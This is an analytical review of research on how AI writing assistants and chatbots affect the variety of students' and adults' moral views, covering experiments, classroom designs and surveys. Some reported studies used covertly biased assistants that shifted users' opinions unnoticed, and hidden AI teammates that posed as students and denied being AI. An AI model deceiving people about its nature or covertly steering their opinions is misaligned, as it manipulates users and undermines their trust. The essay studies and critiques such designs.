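If the writer tells the model what to argue, the text can become more emphatic rather than more neutral. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote a paragraph on each of three political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph on each proposition, based on the person's rating of it, their notes or their finished paragraph. The writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing AI was involved.

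With AI help, writers seemed to readers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Writers also seemed more alike on 22 of 29 characteristics. For example, perceived confidence rose most among writers who had sounded unsure, and its standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5.

A class's essays could therefore become more alike in tone while seeming further apart in position. Suppose readers place half the essays at 30 and half at 70 on a scale of agreement, and AI help moves every essay 5 points further from the middle. The variance rises from 400 to 625. If the help also makes hesitant students sound as sure as everyone else, a teacher could no longer tell which students were still undecided, and those students may have the most to gain from a discussion.

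These results are consistent with the neutral essays about money. People writing those essays could let the model choose the argument, whereas here it had the writer's own opinion to work from. Models seem to hedge more than people do when the choice is left to them. In Kim and colleagues' two-sided debates, 63 per cent of the models' essays took a strong stance, compared with 76 per cent of the human ones.

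The model caused about half as much distortion when writers drafted a full paragraph first as when they gave it only a rating or notes. Across the 20 characteristics that readers scored on a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only a rating, 10.2 when it had notes, and 5 to 6 when it had a full paragraph.

Giving writers the final say offered little further protection. They edited only 23 per cent of the AI paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and just over half of the time one reason they gave was that it reflected their opinion better. Yet most disliked the idea of AI making their positions seem more extreme. Students whose essays are marked might check more carefully, or they might be even happier to sound confident.

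### Writing assistants that favour one side

None of these experiments established whether the writers' own views had changed. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first to test this with a biased writing assistant. The researchers asked 1,506 US adults to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggested sentences from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, whenever they paused. The model had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good when helping half of these participants, and that it is bad when helping the other half.

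A separate group of 500 people judged the sentences in the finished posts. Each assistant roughly doubled writers' tendency to argue for its side and moved the posts' average position by about 0.5 standard deviations. This shift was larger among people who finished quickly, so haste explains part of it. But the shift was still 0.34 standard deviations among those who spent four to six minutes on about five sentences.

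In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of participants who had used the assistant that favoured social media said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with that assistant and by 0.19 with the critical one. The survey took place in the same session, so it measured participants' views only minutes after they wrote.

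Most participants didn't notice the bias. Even among people who disagreed with the assistant, only 30 per cent recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two larger experiments for *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Dolan (2026) reports the details in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help.

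On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant's suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its side than people who wrote alone. If answers had a standard deviation of about one point, that would be roughly twice the effect found in 2023. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole difference.

About 30 per cent of those who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. They may well have disagreed most with the assistant's view to begin with, since Jakesch and colleagues found that opponents of that view accepted fewer suggestions. If so, comparing them with everyone who wrote alone would understate how far their opinions moved. A teacher who finds no AI text in an essay therefore can't conclude that AI didn't affect the writer's opinion.

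The second experiment is closer to moral education, because two of its four topics were the death penalty and whether people with felony convictions should vote. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks beforehand, so they could measure how far each person moved. People who wrote with biased suggestions from GPT-4 shifted towards the side the suggestions supported, and those who wrote alone did not.

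Some participants read a warning about the bias before writing, and others learned of it straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The study could still have missed a small benefit, but a line in the course handbook about biased chatbots is unlikely to do more than a warning just before the task. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so it is unknown whether the shift lasts for weeks.

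*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how such assistants influence people. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written with a biased assistant, and played back each person's session to help them remember it. Many had begun asking themselves whether they agreed with the latest suggestion instead of what they thought. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion and then spent their next sentences arguing against it.

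The team also analysed 1,291 of the writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as bullying or loneliness, had four times the odds of writing about it. Counting only text that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. This link may partly reflect people's own choice of topics, since the assistant continued whatever they had already begun to write. But the experiment assigned the assistants at random, and people given the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying than those who wrote alone.

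A model's suggestions may help a single student. One participant said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the suggestions. But the suggestions might lead a whole class to the same two considerations.

These experiments measured shifts in average opinion, not changes in how widely opinions varied. If half a class used the assistant that favoured social media and half used the critical one, the shifts of 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations would raise the variance of the class's views by about 4 per cent. An ordinary chatbot has no hidden instruction to take a side, so its effect on opinion is probably smaller.

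### What thirty similar essays reveal

Suppose a teacher collects thirty essays on Mara's case. Twenty-four argue, for much the same reasons, that Mara should give her friend a week to own up. The other six each argue something different. The effective number of main arguments is about 2.4.

AI is only one possible cause of similar essays. The students also heard the same lectures, read the same chapter and may have guessed what the teacher thinks. The teacher could compare their essays with ones written on the same question before 2022. Students can also use the same chatbot without depending on it much. In the small experiment described in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), six of the eight people with unlimited access to a model still began their essays themselves.

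Even if chatbots produced the similarity, the students may still disagree as much as before. Ben, for example, wrote that Mara should wait a week, but he still thinks she should stay silent. In the 2023 experiment, people's opinions shifted only about two-fifths as much as their posts did. This comparison is rough because the two scales differ, but it suggests that writers' views change less than their essays do.

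To find out what the students think, the teacher has to ask them separately from the essay. An anonymous vote before the assignment and another a few weeks later would show whether the spread of verdicts had changed, much as the two votes in the Konstanz Method do. To test whether a student understands the essay's argument, the teacher could also change the facts of the case in class and ask whether the argument still holds.

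The loss for Ben's classmates doesn't depend on what he believes. Suppose each student reads four other essays, chosen at random, before the seminar. A student who wrote one of the 24 similar essays has a 37 per cent chance of reading only essays that make the same argument as hers. If the thirty essays had made ten different arguments, with three students making each, no student could have read four essays that all made her own argument.

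Those essays may also persuade readers. In another experiment by Röttger and colleagues, with 7,996 readers, AI-written paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale than human-written ones did. The difference was 2.9 points where AI had most changed how the writer came across. So a classmate who reads Ben's essay could come to believe that Mara should wait a week, although Ben has never thought so.

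## Students discussing dilemmas with a model

In most of the experiments on advice and writing, each person used the model alone. In a dilemma discussion, a student also hears classmates, who may disagree with the model and with one another. Researchers have only begun to test discussions that include a model, and most of the classroom studies so far had no comparison group.

### A hidden teammate

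*When machines join the moral circle* (*British Journal of Educational Technology*, 2026) reports the closest experiment. The researchers recruited 217 university students online and gave them a dilemma in which ten pedestrians suddenly appear in front of a self-driving car carrying one passenger. Students chose whether engineers should program the car to swerve and kill the passenger, stay on course and kill the pedestrians, or pick one of the two at random.

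Each student first made a choice alone and wrote a justification. Students then chatted by text for ten minutes in randomly assigned groups of either three students or two students and a hidden AI teammate, which ran on GPT-5. Each group had to agree on the most moral option. Afterward, every student again made a choice and wrote a justification alone.

The AI teammate had one of two personas. The supportive one was told to affirm ideas, ask the others what they thought and build consensus. The contrarian was told to challenge or dismiss suggestions, interrupt any consensus and be blunt, with an occasional "whatever". Both wrote messages of at most 20 words, made deliberate spelling mistakes and denied being an AI if asked. The software checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted after half of those checks, or about 12 messages in ten minutes. Only about a quarter of the students who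 had an AI teammate identified it correctly, so the results mostly show how people respond to someone they take for another student.

Groups with an AI had one fewer student than the all-human groups, so any difference between them could come from what the AI wrote or from the absence of a third student. Adding groups in which a human actor followed the same instructions as the AI would have separated these effects.

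| Measure | Three people | Supportive AI | Contrarian AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims with a reason or qualification | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Care words as a share of all words | 7.84% | 7.25% | 8.25% |
| Change in moral themes between halves of the chat | 6.48 | 4.16 | 4.72 |
| Estimated chance that a student changed their choice | 17% | 21% | 30% |

### Reasons and moral vocabulary

For the first measure, two coders sorted the students' claims. In Mara's case, "she should report him" would be a bare claim. Adding "because someone else deserved the scholarship" gives it a reason, and adding "unless he owns up first" qualifies it. With the supportive teammate, about ten more claims in every hundred included a reason or a qualification, a difference of around 0.4 standard deviations. The evidence for this is modest (p = 0.028, uncorrected for comparing three groups). A teammate who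 keeps asking "What do u think?" may simply prompt people to explain themselves.

This measure records whether students gave reasons, and it would be just as high if they all gave the same reason. The next measure comes closer to measuring variety. The researchers counted how often students used words linked to each of the five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), using a dictionary that assigns words to each foundation.

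They conclude that contrarian teammates "modestly broadened moral framing", but the figures don't support this. The clearest difference was a slight increase in care language with the contrarian, and care was already the most common kind in every condition. The statistically significant result is for care *relative to authority*, and most of it comes from a fall in authority words, one of the rarer kinds, from about 1.65 per cent of all words in the all-human groups to 1.28 per cent in the contrarian groups.

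Converting the paper's estimates into an effective number of foundations gives about 3.7 for the contrarian groups, 3.9 for the all-human groups and 4.0 for the supportive groups. These differences are too small to support a conclusion, but they are in the opposite direction to the claim.

The dictionary is also a crude measure for this dilemma. A student who types that the car will kill ten people has probably used a care word, whatever they conclude. The counts are also hard to reconcile. The rates for the five foundations add up to nearly 16 per cent of all words, yet 71 per cent of messages contained no moral words. If messages with and without moral words were equally long, more than half the words in the other 29 per cent would have to be moral vocabulary. Perhaps many words counted towards several foundations.

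The paper's other evidence for broadening comes from a network analysis, which maps which kinds of claims and moral language occur within four messages of each other. Well-supported claims clustered around care and fairness in the supportive groups, while reasons also appeared alongside loyalty in the contrarian groups. But the contrarian groups' overall pattern did not differ detectably from that of the all-human groups (p = 0.62). The contrarian groups' reasoning looks more pluralistic mainly in comparison with the supportive groups', and seems to have been roughly as varied as it would have been without AI.

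The strongest sign of narrowing is that moral themes changed less during chats that included an AI teammate. The researchers identified the main moral theme of each stretch of conversation and measured how much the themes changed between the first and second halves of a chat. All-human groups tended to open with care, then move on to fairness, loyalty and sometimes authority, while groups with a supportive AI teammate stayed mostly on care. Compared with all-human groups, the change was 36 per cent smaller with a supportive AI teammate and 27 per cent smaller with a contrarian one. Both differences were statistically significant.

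The researchers describe this as a more stable focus but warn that it can also mean a group has settled too early. It might please a teacher whose students keep wandering off the subject, but it seems to reduce the variety of moral considerations that students hear. The absence of a third student could explain much of this, since a third person brings their own concerns.

### Whether the students' choices converged

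Of the 205 students who gave a final answer, 20.5 per cent changed their choice after the discussion. Their initial choice was the best predictor of whether they changed. Compared with students who had wanted the car to stay on course, those who had wanted it to swerve had about a quarter of the odds of changing, and those who had chosen randomness had nearly seven times the odds.

The persona made no detectable difference, but the experiment could easily have missed one. Only about 42 students changed their choice across all three conditions. The estimated chance of a change was 30 per cent with the contrarian (margin 15 to 51 per cent) and 17 per cent in the all-human groups (margin 7 to 34 per cent). These results are consistent with the contrarian nearly doubling the rate at which students change their minds or having no effect.

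Even a precise estimate would not show whether the students converged, because the analysis records only whether each student changed their choice, not which option they moved to. Suppose 50 of 100 students first choose to swerve, 30 to stay and 20 to leave it to chance, which gives an effective number of choices of 2.8. If ten students then switch from staying to swerving and ten from chance to swerving, the effective number falls to 2.2. If ten students instead switch from swerving to staying and ten switch the other way, it remains 2.8. The paper's analysis would record 20 changes in both cases and could not distinguish them.

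The paper doesn't report how many students made each of the three choices before and after the discussion in each condition, so readers can't calculate the spread of verdicts. Across the whole experiment, only four students switched to the random option, and students who had started with it were the most likely to leave it. That option may well have lost supporters overall, which would narrow the spread if it was a minority choice to begin with. Any such narrowing would have happened with and without AI, and the task encouraged it by asking each group to agree. Deliberative Polls, which barely reduce the spread of opinion, avoid asking for agreement.

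The researchers offer the necessary data on reasonable request. A table with three options, two time points and three conditions would take almost no work to make and would answer the question for this sample.

They measured the variety of moral considerations in each student's written justification, which is close to a measure of moral repertoire. Their index multiplies the entropy of the moral foundations a student used by the average distance in meaning between them. Neither persona detectably changed it. But a student's score before the discussion hardly predicted their score minutes later, which suggests that much of the index is noise. The justifications were so short that one more word about fairness might change a score a lot. Still, the index correlated at 0.68 with two human raters' scores for a fifth of the answers, so it is not all noise.

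### Support, challenge and bluntness

A larger experiment used the same dilemma and persona instructions. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, assigned 905 adults to one of three tasks: the self-driving car dilemma, a film plot, or ranking items that would help survivors of a winter plane crash. Some groups again had hidden AI teammates.

Contrarian AI teammates made people feel less safe speaking up, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation with one contrarian and nearly nine-tenths with two. Raters scored the quality of discussions with one contrarian 0.86 standard deviations lower than that of all-human discussions, and the quality of those with one supportive teammate 0.59 higher. These estimates appear to be for the film-plot task, the statistical model's baseline, so the effects on the moral dilemma may be larger or smaller. Neither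 persona detectably changed how much people's own ethical answers improved.

Contrarian groups were rated lower partly because of how they were scored. One of the three scales reserved its top mark for groups that reached "a clear, well-reasoned consensus", so a teammate whose job is to interrupt consensus will lower that score even if everyone ends up understanding the case better. The finding about safety is more worrying for the variety of views, because a student who already suspects that she is the only one in the room who would report Mara's friend is less likely to say so after somebody has answered her last comment with "idc".

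The two experiments shouldn't count as independent evidence, because their samples may overlap. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, 215 people discussed the car in the same three kinds of group that the smaller experiment used with its 217 participants, and both papers report the same pilot test. Only 61 of the 905 adults in Yan and colleagues' experiment gave their employment status as student, so if the samples do overlap, the 217 were a less typical set of undergraduates than their description suggests.

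Both experiments on the car also combined disagreement with rudeness, but a model can disagree politely. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a model playing devil's advocate was told to begin by agreeing with something, then raise its objection gently or as a question. Neither experiment included a teammate like that, so they provide evidence against a rude contrarian but little about a polite one.

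Teachers have long asked students to play devil's advocate. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people in this role often argue weakly because they don't believe what they are saying. A model can argue fluently for any position, which solves that problem. But Mill wanted students to hear opponents who believed their own arguments, and a model instructed to disagree doesn't meet that standard either.

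The study of dissenting minorities also included a design that comes closer. Junior members of a group wrote confidential comments, and a model rephrased them and presented them to the group as its own opinions. The groups were deciding which employee to promote and which supplier to hire, but the method would suit a class on Mara's case. If 29 students think she should give her friend a week and one thinks she should report him today, that student could send the argument privately and hear it discussed without having to defend it in front of everyone, and the class would be discussing a view that one of its members holds. The teacher would have to check the model's wording, because models easily reverse a writer's meaning when they edit.

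### One perspective or several

Classroom designs differ in how many moral outlooks the model presents, and in who chooses them.

At one extreme, the model answers from the student's own values. *Unpacking student engagement with everyday ethics in GenAI mediated dialogue* (Lakshmi, Thakare and colleagues, 2025) describes a 20-hour course for 23 children aged 10 and 11 at a school in Mumbai. Each child picked a value, such as generosity or resilience, wrote a personal code about it, and then tested the code on a chatbot instructed to answer dilemmas using only that child's values.

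The researchers analysed the chats from one class session of about an hour. Of the children's 431 coded messages, 173 were greetings, procedural remarks or text with no clear meaning. In most of the others, the children took a moral position of their own, applied a value to somebody's situation or explained what the value meant. This shows that children of this age can hold a conversation about values with a chatbot. The study had no comparison group and no test before or after the session, so it can't show that the children learned anything or that their views became more or less alike.

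In theory, such a chatbot should preserve the differences between children, because it reflects back the values each child chose, such as generosity. A personal writing model that learns only from its own author preserves differences in style in a similar way. But any new moral consideration has to come from the teacher or the other children, and this course also included discussions with them.

It is also uncertain how much of each code came from the child. One 10- or 11-year-old's explanation of generosity recommended "contributing to forums or discussions to help others learn or solve problems", which reads more like a chatbot's writing than a child's. If several children had taken their definitions from similar sources, the chatbot would have faithfully returned the same borrowed values to each of them.

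At the other extreme, a Turkish project offers every student the same outlook. *Education and Awareness of Ethical Values with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers secondary school students' moral questions from a single ninth-grade textbook, which the education ministry prepared. The software finds passages relevant to a student's question, and GPT-4o-mini writes an answer based on them. The evaluation measured how often the chatbot gave the answers that experts had set as correct and how closely its answers matched the questions.

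The experiment tested the software, not its effect on students. Still, the scoring rewards uniformity, since a perfect chatbot would give every student in the country the approved answer. The textbook's title, *Adabımuaşeret*, roughly means "good manners", and a school may want a single answer to questions of etiquette. But a student who asks whether to report a friend needs more than the approved answer, and a chatbot that set out two defensible answers could lose marks.

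Other designs present several outlooks. In *From Dialogue to Deliberation* (Smith, Castles and Rosenberg, 2026), engineering students at East Carolina University considered whether a campus should invest in its own small power grid or in paving that absorbs storm water. Working in pairs, they spent about ten minutes interviewing each of three AI characters: a professional engineer, a manager responsible for the budget and a community advocate. The analysis covers 21 of the 24 students in the course.

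Before the interviews, 6 of the 21 students had weighed cost together with risk, sustainability or social effects. Afterwards, 17 referred to more than one perspective and 15 described a change in their reasoning. These numbers are weak evidence of a change because of how the assignment was worded. In the reflection, students had to say how their perspective had changed after the interviews, which ethical concepts had guided them, and what they had learned about balancing money against sustainability. In the earlier assignment, before they had met any of the three characters, they had to choose an option and justify it on economic, technical and ethical grounds. Most students will describe a change when asked to in a graded course, and without a comparison group there is no way to tell how many would have done so after just rereading the case.

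Smith and colleagues also write that the activity supported deliberation "rather than outcome convergence". But they don't report how many students favoured each option beforehand or what the pairs recommended, so readers can't check whether views converged. One student wrote that the interviews hadn't really changed their opinion but had made them consider the economic and ethical reasons for it. If that was typical, students came to consider more reasons but kept their opinions.

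In a study by Seo and colleagues, 15 groups of three students each talked with an AI moderator and AI participants built around care, duty and pragmatism. The 75-minute session follows a workshop game called Judgment Call. Students list the people a technology would affect, then write reviews of it from randomly assigned roles, each combining a person, a value and a stance. They then agree on the main problems and look for solutions. Students rated their own ethical sensitivity higher after the session than before, but every group used the system, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI participants from that of the game, which people can play without AI.

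The researchers consider it an advantage that every group encounters the same stable set of perspectives, and it is one for a university that wants consistent teaching. But if every class in the country talks to the same three characters, classes will become more alike, even though each student will encounter more outlooks than before.

A teacher could avoid this by giving different groups different characters. In the earlier example, 100 students who shared one chatbot ended up with the same six considerations. Suppose instead that each of five groups talks to a chatbot that raises two considerations the other groups don't hear. The students then regroup in fives, one from each original group, to explain and compare what they heard. If they all learn each other's considerations, each student ends up with ten, and so does the class as a whole. Dynamic Moral Profiling could supply the different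 starting points. None of the trials described here has tested this arrangement, and students would need a good discussion to learn all ten considerations.

### Answering alone first

Asking students for their own view before they consult a model takes little effort, and several of these studies did it. The students who discussed the car and the engineers all chose an option alone first. Students who write down their view beforehand can compare it with the model's answer, and the teacher has a record of what the class thought before using the model.

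Cedrone's *Generative AI Use in a Business Ethics Course Assignment* describes an exercise in which students at Harford Community College in Maryland answered questions about technology and privacy before putting the same questions to a chatbot of their choice. They then compared the two sets of answers and graded the chatbot's. Over two semesters, 112 students completed the exercise. Most found the chatbot's answers vague and general, but more than half thought those answers would earn at least a C. When one student referred to the assigned chapter in her question, the chatbot made up facts and attributed them to the chapter.

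The exercise shows that students who are free to choose a chatbot can still end up consulting the same one. Of the 105 students who named the chatbot they used, 88 had picked ChatGPT. The students named seven chatbots in all, but the effective number was about 2. The exercise didn't measure students' moral views, and its subject, privacy in business, is less sharply defined than a dilemma with two sides.

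Cedrone also ended up with over a hundred pairs of answers to the same questions, one by a student and one by a chatbot. Researchers studying narrowing could count the distinct arguments on each side to compare chatbots with ordinary students, whereas the studies of published essays had to rely on writers whom editors had invited. Some students may have used a chatbot for their "own" answer too, so the comparison would probably understate the difference.

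No classroom study found so far has compared students who answered first with students who went straight to the model. The nearest test is Röttger and colleagues' writing experiment, in which the AI caused about half as much distortion when people drafted a full paragraph first. That supports having students answer first, but the experiment varied how much the writer told the AI, and a student who answers privately and then asks an open question tells the chatbot nothing about their view. Any benefit to that student would have to come from commitment to the first answer, which can also make people stubborn.

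### With and without classmates

Teenagers often keep moral questions to themselves because they worry about what their peers will think, and the Turkish project started from this problem. A private chatbot lets them ask, but because nobody else hears the question, a classmate who has wondered about the same thing doesn't find out that she isn't the only one.

Experiments in which each person talks to a model alone can't show what classmates add to a discussion. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), for instance, adults discussed 20 dilemmas one-to-one with a model that reasoned either from duties or from consequences, and judged dilemmas again two weeks later. The study compared the two models with each other and had no group that talked to people.

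Yan and colleagues came closer, though that wasn't their aim. Participants were randomly assigned to discuss the car with two other people, one person and one AI, or two AIs. The 89 participants in the last group had two supportive AI teammates, two contrarian ones, or one of each. The experiment detected no difference between conditions in how much individuals' ethical answers improved, but with about 30 people for each combination of personas, it could have missed a fairly large one.

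The scoring covered how well people recognised the problem, argued and considered other perspectives. But all of these participants also chose one of the three options before the discussion and again afterwards. The most direct test yet of whether replacing classmates with models narrows the range of verdicts would be to compare how much final choices varied among the 89 people who talked only with AIs and among the 93 in all-human groups. A sample this small would reveal only a large effect, and most of the 89 probably believed they were talking to people.

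## What records and surveys of real use show

In the experiments on advice, writing and discussion, researchers decided who used a model and on which dilemma, but young people normally make those choices themselves. Most of them now use chatbots, but figures for general use are little help in estimating how many ask a chatbot what is right.

### Homework, advice and moral questions

The newest UK figures come from *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator, which surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports that 81 per cent of the surveyed children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months.

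News reports can easily misstate what such figures measure. The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (2026) covered the same survey under a Bangla headline that means roughly that teenagers now rely on chatbots to make decisions. The closest figure in the article is that just over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had tried role-play with a chatbot, which could include telling it to act like a person and make decisions. A teenager could do that by having a chatbot play a detective who chooses whom to arrest, without relying on it for her own decisions.

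Other surveys covered more personal uses. *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), from the UK online-safety organisation Internet Matters, includes a figure for advice. *Me, myself and AI* (2025), from the UK research organisation Autonomy, covers AI companions, which are chatbots that can act as a friend or confidant. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports a nationally representative US survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17.

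| Use | Group | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any chatbot, past six months | UK internet users aged 8–17 | 81% | Ofcom |
| AI in free time, ever | US, aged 9–17 | 65% | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| Schoolwork or homework | UK chatbot users aged 8–17 | 53% | Ofcom |
| Advice | UK children who use chatbots | 23% | Internet Matters |
| Company or someone to talk to | UK chatbot users aged 8–17 | 9% | Ofcom |
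| Emotional advice or therapeutic support | UK, aged 18–24 | 40% | Autonomy |

None of these figures measures how many young people ask chatbots moral questions. A child who asks for advice may want to know which shoes to buy or whether to tell a teacher what a friend did. An essay on euthanasia counts as schoolwork, although writing it may be the only time that year the student thinks hard about a moral question. The share of young people who take moral questions to chatbots could therefore be higher or lower than the share who ask for advice. About a fifth of US teenagers also get news from chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026). A chatbot's account of a war or a strike can include moral judgments that the teenager did not request.

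The answers also depend on how the question is worded. The technology news site DIGIT reports earlier Ofcom research from 2026 in which only 56 per cent of 8- to 17-year-olds said they used AI, but 11 per cent had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". The November figure of 9 per cent of users is about 7 per cent of all online children. It seems unlikely that chatbots gained so many young users while fewer children talked to them for company. Differences in wording and sampling are a more plausible explanation, so the two surveys are not good evidence of a trend.

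The number of students who ask for advice also limits how much it can directly narrow a class's views. Combining the Ofcom and Internet Matters figures, which come from different years and samples, suggests that about 19 in 100 online children have asked a chatbot for advice. Suppose 20 students in a class of 100 hold each of the five positions on Mara's case, and 19 students, drawn evenly from the five camps, ask the same chatbot about it. Even if all 19 adopt the chatbot's position, the effective number of views falls only from 5 to 4.7. If a teacher sets the conversation as homework and the whole class adopts that position, it falls to 1. How schools use chatbots could therefore affect the range of views more than children's private use does.

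Students who ask a chatbot for moral advice may be influenced by it even if they don't trust it much. Only one in four young people in the Autonomy survey trusted their AI companion "completely" or "quite a bit". But in experiments by Landes and colleagues, people followed moral advice from a chatbot they had just seen fail.

### What conversation records can add

Records of conversations show what people ask without relying on their memory or candour, but the records are often incomplete. Children of the Digital Age describes a study of young people's chats in which the researchers could read what the young people typed but not the replies. Such records can show that students ask about friendships or fairness, but not whether they all get the same answer. Even a full transcript doesn't show what the student thought a month later.

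Moral questions can also make up a tiny share of the messages in a company's logs even when many students ask them. If each of 100 students sends a chatbot 200 messages a year, two of them about a moral problem, only 1 per cent of the messages concern morals, yet every student has asked for moral advice. Messages are hard to classify too. A request for help with an essay on assisted dying is both schoolwork and a moral question, and if the student's grandfather is ill, it may also be a request for advice.

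The logs that Qiu and colleagues analysed do follow variety over time, but the trend differed between models.

### Whether public writing has become more alike

Researchers can obtain public writing more easily than private chats, and its style has become more uniform. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) collected 318,490 stories from a Reddit creative-writing forum, 379,583 local news articles from the US site Patch and 80,238 computer-science abstracts. The stories and abstracts date from January 2018 to November 2024, and the news articles end a year earlier. The researchers scored the complexity of the writing in each text, then calculated the variance of the scores for each month.

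After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance declined in all three collections. It had already been falling among the abstracts, and the decline became nearly three times as steep. The stories had shown no clear trend before the release, but their variance then began to fall. The variance among the news articles dropped immediately and then continued to fall gradually.

The researchers also used detection software to estimate what share of the texts AI had written, and tested whether that share helped predict the variance in later months. It did for stories and abstracts but not for news. The result for stories is fragile, because the test used the previous 20 months of both the share and the variance, so it had to fit about 40 coefficients to 63 months of data.

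An experiment gives firmer evidence that models can cause such a change. The team had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite 2,000 stories and abstracts published before ChatGPT existed. The variance fell in most cases, by as much as half, but not when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. Measured by comparing embeddings, the rewritten texts stayed close to the originals in meaning, with 87 per cent of similarity scores above 0.95. That measure could easily miss a single reversed verdict, like the one Claude Haiku introduced into a student's essay on self-driving cars.

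Another part of the study used 3,641 texts by people who had also answered a questionnaire about their moral values. Sourati and colleagues trained software to infer those values from the texts, then tested it on versions that language models had rewritten. Its accuracy fell from 0.640 to 0.578, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would score 0.521. Rewriting removed about half of the software's advantage over guessing. For texts by a different set of writers, rewriting also made the software label more Republicans' texts as the work of Democrats.

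Some of the detailed findings are less solid. For example, the paper reports that rewriting weakened the link between valuing loyalty and using words about friends, but the correlation barely fell, from 0.075 to 0.060.

The models rewrote the texts long after people had written them, so the rewriting did not change the writers' own values. Texts can therefore become more alike while their writers differ as much as before. A teacher reading thirty polished essays on Mara's case might no longer be able to tell which students care most about loyalty, and might wrongly conclude that they all think alike.

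### The argument that thought follows expression

Three of the same researchers, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, March 2026) that the narrowing won't stop at style. Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, a news article from their university, describes it as an opinion paper.

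They argue that language models can make people's language, perspectives and reasoning more alike. Models favour probable wording, so people who write with them produce more typical text. Cues in people's surroundings also affect which ideas come to mind, and a model that gives millions of people similar suggestions makes those cues the same for everyone. People may then come to treat the framings they meet most often as normal. Finally, if models always present an answer as an orderly series of steps, people may start to regard that as the correct way to reason.

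People reason in different ways. The article cites research in which Native American Menominee children often grouped animals by shared habitat or mutual dependence, while European-American children tended to group them by biological category. In an ethics class, one student might work out what Mara owes her friend by reviewing the history of their friendship, while another lists considerations and weighs them. If chatbots always produce the list, the first student may come to think that she hasn't been reasoning at all. Counting verdicts, or even considerations, wouldn't reveal that loss.

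The evidence gets weaker at each step of the argument. In one experiment the article reviews, Indian participants who wrote about topics such as food with a model's help produced essays more like Americans' essays, with fewer references to local rituals. This was a change in what people wrote while using the model. The experiments on biased writing assistants did find changes in opinion, but those assistants had instructions to take a side. The researchers say that long-term studies of how models affect memory and reasoning are lacking. The argument describes a plausible way for students' moral views to narrow, but it depends most on repeated exposure causing a lasting change in thought, and nobody in the article's review has observed that over years.

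### Kaggle code: similar wording, varied approaches

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) challenges the assumption that ideas converge when wording does. Burtch analysed 61,565 public submissions made between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to solve the same data problem with code.

The code converged strongly even on the choice of "seed", a number that makes a program's random steps come out the same way each time. Programmers generally consider the choice unimportant, and many pick 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. At ChatGPT's release, about 42 per cent of the submissions that set a seed used 42, and the share was rising by 0.3 percentage points a month. The rise then accelerated to about 1.2 points a month, according to Burtch's regression table (the text gives 0.92, which is the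 increase in the rate). By May 2026 the share was 91.9 per cent.

Burtch measured similarity in two ways to find out whether approaches had converged too. The first counts the words and symbols in the code, singly and in adjacent pairs, and gives more weight to rare ones. The second uses embeddings from a model trained to recognise programs that do similar jobs. Burtch tested both measures on artificial programs that combined five problem-solving methods with five styles of naming variables. The word count grouped programs by naming style, while the embeddings grouped them by method. In the real submissions, he removed programmers' comments, masked the seeds and compared entries only within the same contest.

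Competition entries became more alike in wording after ChatGPT's release. The average distance between entries had been steady at about 0.78, and the new trend implies a fall of roughly 0.07 by mid-2026. The estimated change in trend for the entries' approaches was less than half as large and could be due to chance. The pattern was the same among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners who rely on AI doesn't explain it.

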